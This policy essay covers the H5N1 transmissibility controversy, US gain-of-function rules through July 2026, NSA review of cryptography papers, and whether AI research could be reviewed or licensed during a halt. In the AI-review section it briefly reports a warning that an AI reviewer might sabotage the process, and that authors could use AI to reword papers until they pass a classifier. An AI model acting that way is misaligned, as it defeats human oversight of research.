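The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams, both funded by the US government, wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

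The teams used ferrets, the standard animal model for human flu. Fouchier's group introduced a few mutations into H5N1 and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air between cages. Kawaoka's group took a virus from the 2009 flu pandemic and gave it a mutated surface protein from H5N1. The resulting virus also spread through the air.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, and newspapers reported the story. By then he had submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted one to *Nature*.

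The NSABB examined the manuscripts that autumn. In December it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the findings only if they left out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board thought the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the risk of misuse. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* adds that authorised researchers would still receive the full methods under the plan.

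In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended it, and it lasted about a year.

The plan for the papers failed much sooner. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in Geneva, and 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. American officials then asked the NSABB to look at revised manuscripts. In March the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's.

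The board had partly changed its mind about the danger. The revised papers gave more information about transmission, and Fouchier's made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. But Ken Berns, a board member, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*, which was that the board had found no good international mechanism for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* likewise blames the lack of any authority able and willing to decide who should see the full text, since one laboratory was Dutch and one of the journals was international.

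*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012. Fouchier first needed permission from the Dutch government. European Union export rules cover the technology for producing certain pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves, and Dutch officials decided that sending the final manuscript to an American journal counted as an export. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest and received it in late April. *Science* published his paper in June.

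Erasmus Medical Center already had an export licence for Fouchier's paper, but it went to court to argue that it hadn't needed one. The export rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and the centre argued that the paper qualified. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem disagreed, partly because it thought the experiments had a practical aim. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds, because the centre already had its licence, and did not decide whether one had been required. The licensing process was the only legally compulsory review in the affair, and it ended in permission to publish.

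None of these reviews kept the methods secret for long. The two papers came out about seven and eight months after the board first examined the manuscripts. A delay that long could be useful if somebody used it to prepare a vaccine or fix a vulnerability, but most of this one was spent arguing about publication.

The dispute also gave the papers far more publicity than an ordinary virology result would have had. The board was not wholly responsible, since Fouchier's announcement started the publicity. Still, anyone looking for a way to make bird flu more contagious now knew which two papers to read and that the method worked. The researchers' moratorium, which nobody had the power to impose on all of them, delayed more research than the review did.

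### From papers to proposals

American officials learned from the affair that they had no general policy for such experiments. Over the next 13 years they issued a series of policies.

| Date | Measure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal dual-use policy | Proposals that combined one of 15 listed agents with one of seven listed effects |
| February 2013 | H5N1 framework | Work likely to let H5N1 spread through the air among mammals; extended to H7N9 flu in August |
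| September 2014 | Institutional dual-use policy | The same agents and effects, with duties for universities and other institutions |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals |
| 2017 | Department-level review | Proposals involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential |
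| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research |

Gain-of-function research, in its broad sense, gives an organism a new or stronger property, and much of it is harmless. In policy debates, the term usually means research that makes a pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. Epstein blames this double meaning for a decade of confusion.

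The 2012 policy would have flagged both H5N1 projects at the proposal stage, because it listed H5N1 among its agents and greater transmissibility among its effects. The funding agency could then have asked for changes or refused to pay. Officials had found in 2012 that they could not hold back part of a finished paper. The stricter 2013 framework set seven compulsory conditions for funding such H5N1 experiments. One was that the researchers expected to share their information broadly, so officials would not fund an experiment if they expected its results to stay secret.

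Another of the seven conditions, which Epstein considers the most important, is that the virus could also evolve naturally. If it could not, a laboratory accident or theft would be almost the only way for it to cause an outbreak, and studying it would not protect anyone.

Accidents at government laboratories prompted the 2014 pause. The laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. The pause lasted until December 2017, with an exception for work urgently needed for public health or national security. During the pause, the Cambridge Working Group argued for curtailing such experiments until someone had measured the risks. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, countered that the work was safe and essential.

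The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. A day earlier, President Trump signed the executive order and told officials to replace the policy within 120 days, but the replacement was more than ten months late. In June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025), the main federal funder of medical research, began terminating or suspending projects that fell under the order.

### The policy of July 2026

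The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has the date 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines in two parts. The work must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and it must be work that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

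- making an agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine;
- conferring resistance to treatment, or helping the agent evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a host population more susceptible;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The policy also covers "potential" dangerous research, which could lead to one of these outcomes but may not. The government can still fund this research after a review meant to ensure that it will not become dangerous. A separate prohibition covers life-science research in countries of concern, and research abroad with institutions or individuals on a government list.

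Before applying for funding, the lead researcher must attest in writing whether the proposal meets either definition. An official at the university or company then certifies the application. If the work might qualify, an institutional committee of at least five experts helps analyse its risks and benefits. The funding agency also checks the proposal itself, and if it is still considering a potentially dangerous project, it sends the file to a single national review body.

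That body is to include specialists in law enforcement and national security as well as biology, and should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Each year it may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists answered "no", which gives them some reason to answer carefully.

A researcher whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Scientists or institutions that violate the rules can lose their current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. Award terms must also make compliance material to the government's payments, so falsely attesting to compliance could lead to a fraud claim.

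The policy is much weaker on publication. Journals "should consider" review procedures for potentially dangerous work, and editors could consider examining such manuscripts more strictly. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. The official page for the policy, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), states that the policy is not intended to impede researchers' ability to publish.

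A project that goes through national review needs a risk mitigation plan, which may limit how the team shares information or require it to alert a publisher before submitting a manuscript. The plan is a condition of the grant, so a scientist who takes the money must follow it. This is closer to compulsory prepublication control than anything the NSABB could impose in 2011, and the scientist knows the terms before starting work.

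Purely computational research is not prohibited, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a listed foreign entity. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The exemption makes sense if the laboratory is the place to stop a dangerous design, because a design can't infect anyone until someone builds it. But the exemption gives no protection if someone publishes a design and a laboratory outside the system builds it.

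The policy only partly covers privately funded work. An institution that receives federal life-science money must screen all its life-science research and report potentially dangerous private projects each year. An institution that receives none is only encouraged to do the same, although refusing may affect its chances of getting federal money later. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law.

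### How much the reviews caught

Journals and funders have flagged very little. Rappert collected the figures available in 2014:

| Reviewer | Submissions | Flagged for security | Rejected for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after the 2003 guidelines | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | Not given |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology manuscripts | 28 | 0 |
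| Wellcome Trust, 2009–early 2014 | Not given | 2 grant applications | 0 |

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, rejected both applications on scientific merit. Denmark, which licenses projects with direct weapons potential, had identified no publications of concern.

At these rates the microbiology journals gave extra scrutiny to about one manuscript in 5,300, and the *Nature* group flagged about one in 2,600. Review on that scale placed almost no burden on the average author. How much danger it averted is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many harmful papers passed unnoticed. Rappert is reluctant to find the low numbers reassuring. The United States had spent billions of dollars on biodefence research after 2001, much of it on work likely to raise concerns, and many scientific bodies had warned that researchers were largely unaware of how others might misuse their findings.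 The numbers may therefore be low partly because authors and reviewers failed to recognise some of the dangers.

Counting formal rejections also misses informal changes. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that editors have several times persuaded authors to remove or modify details. Some scientists may have dropped an idea before writing a proposal, and no count would include them.

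Review of proposals has also affected few projects. The 2014 pause applied to about 20 NIH projects, and the agency later exempted roughly half of them. Under the system that replaced it, the health department had reviewed only three projects by early 2023. The number may be so low because the definition of what needed review was narrow, or because funding officials seldom referred projects for review.

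### Whether reviewers agreed

The H5N1 case is the closest thing to a test of whether reviewers decide consistently. Within about two months, the NSABB and the Geneva meeting considered the same two experiments and reached opposite conclusions. The comparison is imperfect because the Geneva group heard additional information that was not public. But the board then reversed itself, and even with the revised text, a third of those voting still opposed full publication of Fouchier's paper. Since specialists who spent months on two papers disagreed this much, committees at hundreds of universities will probably disagree more.

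People who would have to run such committees expect the same. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, analysed a two-day workshop at which 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the 2024 policy. Participants supported its aims but found its wording ambiguous, and some said they did not know how to apply it or explain it to scientists. One feared that two institutions would interpret the same rules differently. The participants were invited, the policy was not yet in force, and the workshop did not measure how often institutions would disagree about the same proposal.

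### What the delays cost

The clearest effect of the recent rules has been to pause research while officials write new ones. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects identified as potentially dangerous remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements. Some scientists have therefore been waiting since the spring or summer of 2025 for a final decision on whether their work is forbidden.

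The July policy sets inconsistent deadlines for guidance. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue it, until 17 November 2026, and another gives departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027. NIH adopted the earlier date. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running record of regulatory changes, still listed the policy under future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. No agency appears to have issued any by early December.

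A pause like this prevents dangerous experiments, at least in laboratories that depend on federal money. It also stops projects that a review might have cleared in 90 days, and the people running them may lose staff or move to another subject.

### Too vague, and too weak

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the 2026 policy's vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will support. The policy's definitions support this concern. A "biological agent" is any microorganism or toxin capable of causing disease or other harm in a living thing, and one of the seven outcomes is a change in which tissues a virus infects. Researchers routinely make such changes, for instance when they weaken a virus for a vaccine by adapting it to new cells.

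Most such work would fall outside the policy because it could not have "significant negative societal consequences". But the policy then relies on that phrase to distinguish a pandemic risk from ordinary microbiology, and its examples range from a surge in hospital admissions to trade losses in farming. It defines potentially dangerous research as work that relevant experts would expect to produce a listed outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". Under that standard, a cautious university might send dozens of projects for review, while a more relaxed one might send none. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other specialists object to the restrictions themselves, warning that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

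Critics on the other side doubt that the government will enforce what it announces. In September, the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the executive order's deadlines had passed without a new policy, and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virus research. Epstein criticizes the content of the 2024 policy, which had dropped the condition that a virus could arise naturally, so officials could approve creating a pathogen that would otherwise never have threatened anyone. The policy also covered only government-funded work, and workshop participants feared that risky projects would move to places with less oversight.

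These complaints are compatible because a vague rule that relies on scientists to report themselves can burden careful researchers, who will report anything doubtful, and still miss careless or dishonest ones. The random audits in the 2026 policy partly address this problem, but they examine attestations made to federal agencies, which privately funded laboratories do not make.

### Why biology was easier to review

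For most of this period, reviewers could begin with a list. The 2012 policy did not cover laboratories that used none of its 15 listed agents, and their staff could establish this quickly without predicting what their research might lead to. The 2026 policy replaces a limited list of pathogens with an approach centred on the potential consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). This should catch dangerous organisms that nobody thought to list, but it requires a judgement about far more projects.

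The number of laboratories is also limited, because working with dangerous pathogens takes samples, trained staff and secure facilities. A reader of Fouchier's paper would have needed all three to repeat his experiment. The field was so small that 39 people could announce a moratorium on the work. The transformer's inventors, by contrast, needed only one machine.

Public money gave officials most of their power. NIH had paid for the work in both Rotterdam and Wisconsin, so American officials had some influence over a Dutch laboratory outside American jurisdiction. They would have had much less influence over a company that paid for its own experiments, as the leading AI developers do.

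## Could AI papers be reviewed before publication?

Cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes, is a closer precedent for AI than biology. Its sensitive results were equations and programs, which readers could use without samples or a secure laboratory. In the late 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried to limit what university researchers published on the subject. It ended up with a voluntary system of prepublication review.

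### How the NSA tried to limit academic cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did almost all advanced cryptography in secret. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. The NSA feared that published research would give foreign governments codes it could not break, or alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used. It also worried about American equipment, some in service for more than thirty years.

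The NSA first tried to control funding for cryptography research. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, recounts that in 1975 the agency claimed sole authority to fund this research and tried to stop grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American basic science. NSF's lawyers found no basis for the claim. Two years later, NSF nonetheless agreed to show the NSA its cryptography proposals, but it would not accept objections without reasons.

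In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers on cryptography might break the arms export laws. The institute was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, it held the symposium anyway, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that their universities would back the presenters if the government prosecuted. The NSA's director denied any attempt to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

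The government did act officially against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The university had applied for a patent on Davida's encryption device, and the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reasons and did not say how to appeal. After public protests, the government lifted the order in June 1978.

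In 1980 the NSA objected to NSF grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA public-key encryption system. NSF funded both, but it required Adleman to report any result that might need classification and to withhold it for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, MIT, negotiated different wording. It thought such terms unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts.

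### The voluntary system

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at the NSA's request. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The agency wanted a law making it a crime to publish certain cryptographic information without permission. The group rejected the proposal, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was needed.

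In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly, with any requests for cuts or delays and as much explanation as it could give. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or comply.

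Davida, a member of the group, opposed even this voluntary system. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real systems, and that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one. A committee of NSF advisers also objected. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*, they preferred only to tell the NSA what a paper contained and let the agency go to court if it wanted to stop publication.

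By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, or about one in 23, a far higher rate than biology journals later reported. In both cases the agency and the authors reached an agreement.

Pierce still judged that the system had failed. Many cryptographers regarded it as censorship, and most of the people the group had hoped to enlist were ignoring it. The NSA wanted uniform review, which a voluntary system could not guarantee. The arrangement also did not bind the agency, which was already threatening to enforce stricter laws. Pierce probably understates participation, since the field published fewer than 100 papers a year and 46 is a substantial share of that. But the agency worried most that a radical breakthrough, which Wallerstein calls a "blockbuster" paper, might slip past the reviewers, and even high participation would not prevent that.

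The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) gives a more favorable account. It reports that after fifteen years the procedure was still in effect, the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and academic research showed no long-term chilling effect. Pierce's criticism and the council's praise both stem from authors' freedom to reject the NSA's advice. That freedom gave authors little to fear from review, but it also meant the NSA could not rely on the system to prevent publication.

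Voluntary restraint has sometimes worked better. Pierce compares the systems used for the American press in the two world wars. The first was largely ineffective because publications outside it printed the censored information. In the Second World War, the government issued a narrow code listing specific kinds of military information, and compliance was generally good. It presumably also helped that most editors wanted to win the war. A voluntary system for AI would need a similarly short list and researchers who agreed that the danger was real.

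### Export controls on encryption

The government's power to compel cryptographers came from export law. The State Department's arms regulations covered cryptographic devices and related "technical data", which included any technology that "advances the state-of-the-art" in an area of significant military use. Explaining such data to a foreigner at a conference in the United States could count as an export. In a 1978 internal memorandum, the Justice Department advised that using these rules to restrain private cryptographers' ideas was unconstitutional, but the rules stayed in force.

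Officials also used the export rules outside cryptography. In August 1982, three government departments threatened the organisers of an optical engineering symposium in San Diego with penalties under these rules, and the organisers withdrew more than 100 unclassified papers. The departments didn't need to win in court, because few scientists will risk prison to give a talk. The draft treaty is worded as broadly as those rules were, so officials could use it the same way.

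The controls lasted longer for products than for papers. In 1996 most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits still needed a State Department licence for export. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Later that year, the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to the milder rules of the Commerce Department. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government.

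By then online shopping depended on strong encryption, and American companies were losing business to foreign ones that sold it. Bernstein's lawsuit added legal pressure. The controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption in commercial products for years, but anybody could still read the methods in a library.

### How a mandatory AI scheme would work

Scher includes compulsory prepublication review among the ways to verify a halt, but ranks it only eighth of 12 measures for monitoring declared organisations. High-risk organisations and researchers, such as those whose lawful work resembles prohibited work, would submit their results to the verification authorities before publishing. Officials would check that the results did not come from prohibited research, perhaps using automated classifiers (software that sorts documents into categories) to speed up the checks. The proposal does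 not specify a procedure, but a government could borrow much of one from the cryptography system and from the rules that American courts impose on censors.

A review scheme would have to specify who must submit papers. Covering only high-risk organisations would spare most of the field, but it would miss work like the paper that introduced byte-pair encoding to machine translation, which came from a University of Edinburgh translation group that nobody would have considered high-risk. To catch such work, the scheme would have to cover everyone who publishes on machine learning.

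Publication is also harder to define than it was in 1981. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* describes how AI researchers submit short papers to international conferences and often post them as preprints at the same time, so anyone can read them before peer review. They usually upload the code too, and sometimes the trained model. Companies announce results in blog posts. In July 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used a tweet to announce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem (Hammersley, 2026, *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?*).

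A workable rule would cover disclosure in any form, outside an approved group, that tells a competent reader how to reproduce the method. Public code is the most awkward case because programmers may update it several times a day, too often for anyone to review each change in time. Scher accepts that researchers in high-risk categories would have to stop working in public repositories. Talks would also be hard to review, since officials could approve the slides but not the answers to questions afterwards.

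The reviewer would check whether the method was already public, because suppressing a public method would achieve little. For a new method, the reviewer would estimate how much training computation it saved compared with the best published alternative, and check whether the saving grew with scale and whether the method helped people train models outside monitored facilities. The reviewer could then clear the paper, ask for cuts to it, or try to stop its publication.

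An American court would probably find NSF's 60-day limit too long. A stricter rule might allow ten days for an initial decision and 30 days in total, after which the author could publish unless a judge ordered otherwise. Prepublication review would also have to come before peer review. The NSA disliked having journals consider papers while it was still checking them, because outside referees already had the manuscript.

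The cryptography committee is a good model for appeals in one respect, because the agency that objected to a paper appointed only a minority of the members. A compulsory scheme would need more than that, since in the United States the government would have to go to court and prove its case. The government might also be unable, as the NSA was, to explain an objection without revealing what it wanted to hide. For example, telling an author that a minor-looking technique is too important to publish would confirm that the technique works.

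Scher also suggests that researchers register their plans in advance, much as biologists now submit proposals. This would mainly prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. It would spare some researchers from finishing work they could not publish, but officials would have to judge the results before they were known.

### How many reviewers it would need

The NSA's task was tiny. At two hours each, 100 papers a year would occupy one person for about six weeks.

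Most AI researchers post their preprints on arXiv, a server that also covers physics, mathematics and other fields. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. At that rate, it would receive about 484,000 a year, and if a fifth were on machine learning, reviewers would face roughly 100,000 papers a year. The true share may be higher, since submissions to arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years (Avasthi, 2026).

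Reviewing 100,000 papers at two hours each would take 200,000 hours. A full-time reviewer who works 1,700 hours a year could review 850 papers, so reviewing all of them in a year would take about 118 reviewers. Two hours is enough to read a short paper, but not to check its code or repeat an experiment. The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on how many papers need a closer look, which might take 20 hours per paper.

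| Hours for the first review | No second review | 5% get a second review | 20% get a second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour, with help from a classifier | 29 | 88 | 265 |
| Two hours | 118 | 176 | 353 |
| Six hours | 353 | 412 | 588 |

Governments could easily afford this many reviewers. Even 588 of them at $250,000 each would cost about $147 million a year, far less than one large AI data centre. Finding suitable people would be harder, because a reviewer has to recognise an important advance before the rest of the field does. The leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so 588 reviewers would equal nearly 12% of that workforce. A halt would put some of those people out of work, which would help recruitment.

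The number of papers may also keep rising. If it doubled every two years, reviewing them would take about 3,800 reviewers after a decade, up from 118. A halt would discourage some research, but AI systems now help to write papers and would probably continue to do so.

The preprint server already faces a version of this problem. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers, although volunteer moderators check only whether a paper is suitable, not whether it is dangerous. On 1 October the server limited each person to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Avasthi objects that the supply of volunteers now determines how much science enters the record. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers in October, so the limit has not yet reduced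 the total. An overworked censor might impose similar quotas with the force of law.

Classifiers could save much of the labour, as assumed in the top row of the table. But authors could use an AI system to reword a paper until it passed a similar classifier. Discussing automated review of code, Scher warns that people might trick the AI reviewer or that the reviewer might sabotage the process. A classifier would also flag some lawful papers, and because nearly all papers are lawful, even a small error rate could catch many of them.

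Scher's narrower scheme would be much cheaper. If it covered 5% of the papers and each got six hours, 18 reviewers would be enough.

### What the reviewers would have to judge

Dangerous papers were rare in both biology and cryptography. Machine learning is different because, as Shevlane explains, the whole field tries to build better AI systems. In a typical project, researchers change a model's design or training, test it on standard tasks and report that it did better than similar models. If that claim is true, the project is the kind of research the limits would restrict. Reviewers would therefore spend most of their time deciding which of thousands of claimed improvements were real, general and large, and little time looking for suspicious topics.

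Papers on efficiency are the most obvious difficulty. A method that makes a finished model cheaper to run also makes training cheaper, even though it looks harmless under a ban on research that improves training. This is because developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successes, and each attempt requires running the model.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, can have the same effect. Researchers studying how transformers pick up patterns from a prompt had identified a simple copying mechanism. In 2022 a Stanford group tested a rival design for this copying ability to find out why it performed worse than transformers, and then improved it.

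Safety research has also made AI systems more capable. Several researchers concerned about AI risk helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback because they wanted AI systems to pursue what people actually want. In this method, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times larger. The method then made ChatGPT possible. A strict reviewer would have blocked it for raising capability, and developers would have lost one of their main tools for making models behave well.

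A reviewer could reasonably allow some of these papers even if they raise capability, because a halt is supposed to buy time for safety research. The reviewer would then have to weigh a safety benefit against a capability gain when neither is easy to measure, and different reviewers would weigh them differently. Reviewers often disagree even about scientific merit, which they have years of practice judging. In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, gave 882 submissions to two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them.

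A paper's importance also becomes clear only with time. The transformer paper reported better translations for much less training computation, so a reviewer who looked at measured savings would probably have noticed it. But many other papers of the period made similar claims and had little lasting influence. Gundlach's team also found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a test on small models would have understated it. Reviewers would have to block hundreds of papers that turn out not to matter or miss the one that does.

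Reviewers could reduce the damage by delaying publication while somebody tested a method at larger scale. The test would require registered computers, and the government would then be doing the research it had banned.

### How companies already restrict publication

AI developers have experimented with limits on publication for years. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, and released larger versions in stages until November. Two graduate students published their own copy in August. Shevlane, who interviewed members of the AI research community about this and later attempts, found that people who wanted to restrict sharing because of the risks made slow progress and met resistance from other researchers.

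Commercial motives have since changed publication much more than concern about risk did. Drawing on interviews with seven current and former researchers, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 on new publication rules at Google DeepMind. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company also forbids some papers altogether.

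Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's. A reviewer with an interest in the result can easily stretch a rule about sensitive methods to cover embarrassing results, and a government reviewer might do the same.

Meta, long one of the most open companies, followed later in 2025. Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that its fundamental research laboratory had to put papers through additional review. Some employees thought this limited their scientific freedom, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. Heise reported in *FAIR* that a spokesperson said Meta had not prevented researchers from publishing.

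Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had negotiated for significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets. Yet Anthropic's chief executive had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had agreed. One source told Reuters that the information companies want to protect often overlaps with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

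Employees at DeepMind's London office have protested against contract clauses that forbid them to criticise the company, according to Wilkins (2026), *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. The clauses concern criticism more than technical methods, but they could discourage staff from reporting that their employer was breaking the rules of a halt.

Companies can impose limits on publication by contract, but a court would probably strike down a six-month embargo that an American official imposed on a university.

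It is unclear how much this secrecy slows AI down. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) counts it among the limits on the pace of progress. Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Albergotti that commercial pressure now keeps companies from sharing some research openly. Staff at other leading laboratories usually say that secrecy makes no difference, because researchers change employers so often that the findings might as well be public. Neither side offers numbers. Under a halt, researchers would have fewer jobs to move between, so secrecy might slow progress more than it does now.

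### Research that no reviewer would see

A company can use a method it keeps secret from competitors, and much of the industry publishes very little. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports that John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues studied all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint. Together the companies produced one in every 1,000 AI papers published in 2025. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria.

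The study did not count blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer, and it covered only private companies, so it left out Google and Meta. Even so, one in 1,000 would be about 100 of the 100,000 papers published each year. Spending 20 hours on each would take a little over one full-time reviewer. The other reviewers would work on papers from universities and listed companies, while OpenAI and Anthropic could continue most of their research without submitting it for review.

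Governments could also require companies to hand over internal results, but such inspections would depend on the company's honesty or on inspectors with access to its computers. Compulsory review might even encourage secrecy, because a researcher who expects a refusal can keep the result inside the company, where it would be harder for inspectors to discover than a published paper.

The other large gap is research from countries outside the scheme. Authors at the main AI conferences come from all over the world, and readers in every member country can immediately read a preprint posted in a non-member country. A government could forbid its citizens to publish abroad, and could block foreign websites if it were willing to censor the internet, but it could not stop foreigners from making the same discovery.

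Public-key cryptography shows how long a discovery might stay suppressed. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the central idea by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both secret until 1997, but academics in the United States published the idea in 1976 and essentially the same method, RSA, in 1977. Complete secrecy therefore kept the method from the public for only about four years, even though few people outside government were then working on the problem. Tens of thousands of people now know enough to work on better ways of training AI, so a halt that lasted for decades would have to suppress the same discovery many times.

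## What would licensing AI researchers involve?

A licence usually covers a product, a place, a project or a person. American regulators certify the design of a new airliner and register each laboratory that holds anthrax. British regulators approve programmes of animal experiments, and medical boards license individual doctors. A researcher licence is most like a doctor's, because it belongs to one person, who cannot lawfully do the work without it.

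### What AI proposals would license

Most proposals for AI would license models or the companies that make them. Mark and Scher use three American regulators as templates. Aviation regulators approve an aircraft's design and then, separately, its manufacture. Drug regulators oversee a medicine through several stages of testing, and nuclear regulators require one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. A similar AI agency could require a company to get approval before training a model, releasing its weights or offering online access to it. The company would hold all these permissions, so an engineer who changed jobs would not take them along.

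The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would not license individual researchers either, though it comes close. Each country would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near restricted subjects and penalises violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The authorities would have a list of researchers, but could not bar them from the profession.

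No major plan for a halt appears to include licensing individual AI researchers, though several other fields license or vet individual scientists.

### Personal licences for animal research

Britain's present law has required separate licences for the person, the project and the place involved in animal experiments since 1986. The personal licence lists the procedures and kinds of animal it covers, and a new researcher works under supervision until competent. Scientists in Great Britain carried out 2.54 million procedures in 2025, according to the Home Office.

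The Animals in Science Regulation Unit's annual report for 2024 lists 13,311 active personal licences, including 2,164 granted that year. The annual fee is £329. The unit had the equivalent of about 34 full-time employees, or one for every 394 licence holders. They also handled 2,315 project licences and 134 establishments. The unit aims to decide on new projects within 40 working days, or 55 for complex ones. The report does not give the number of personal licences refused.

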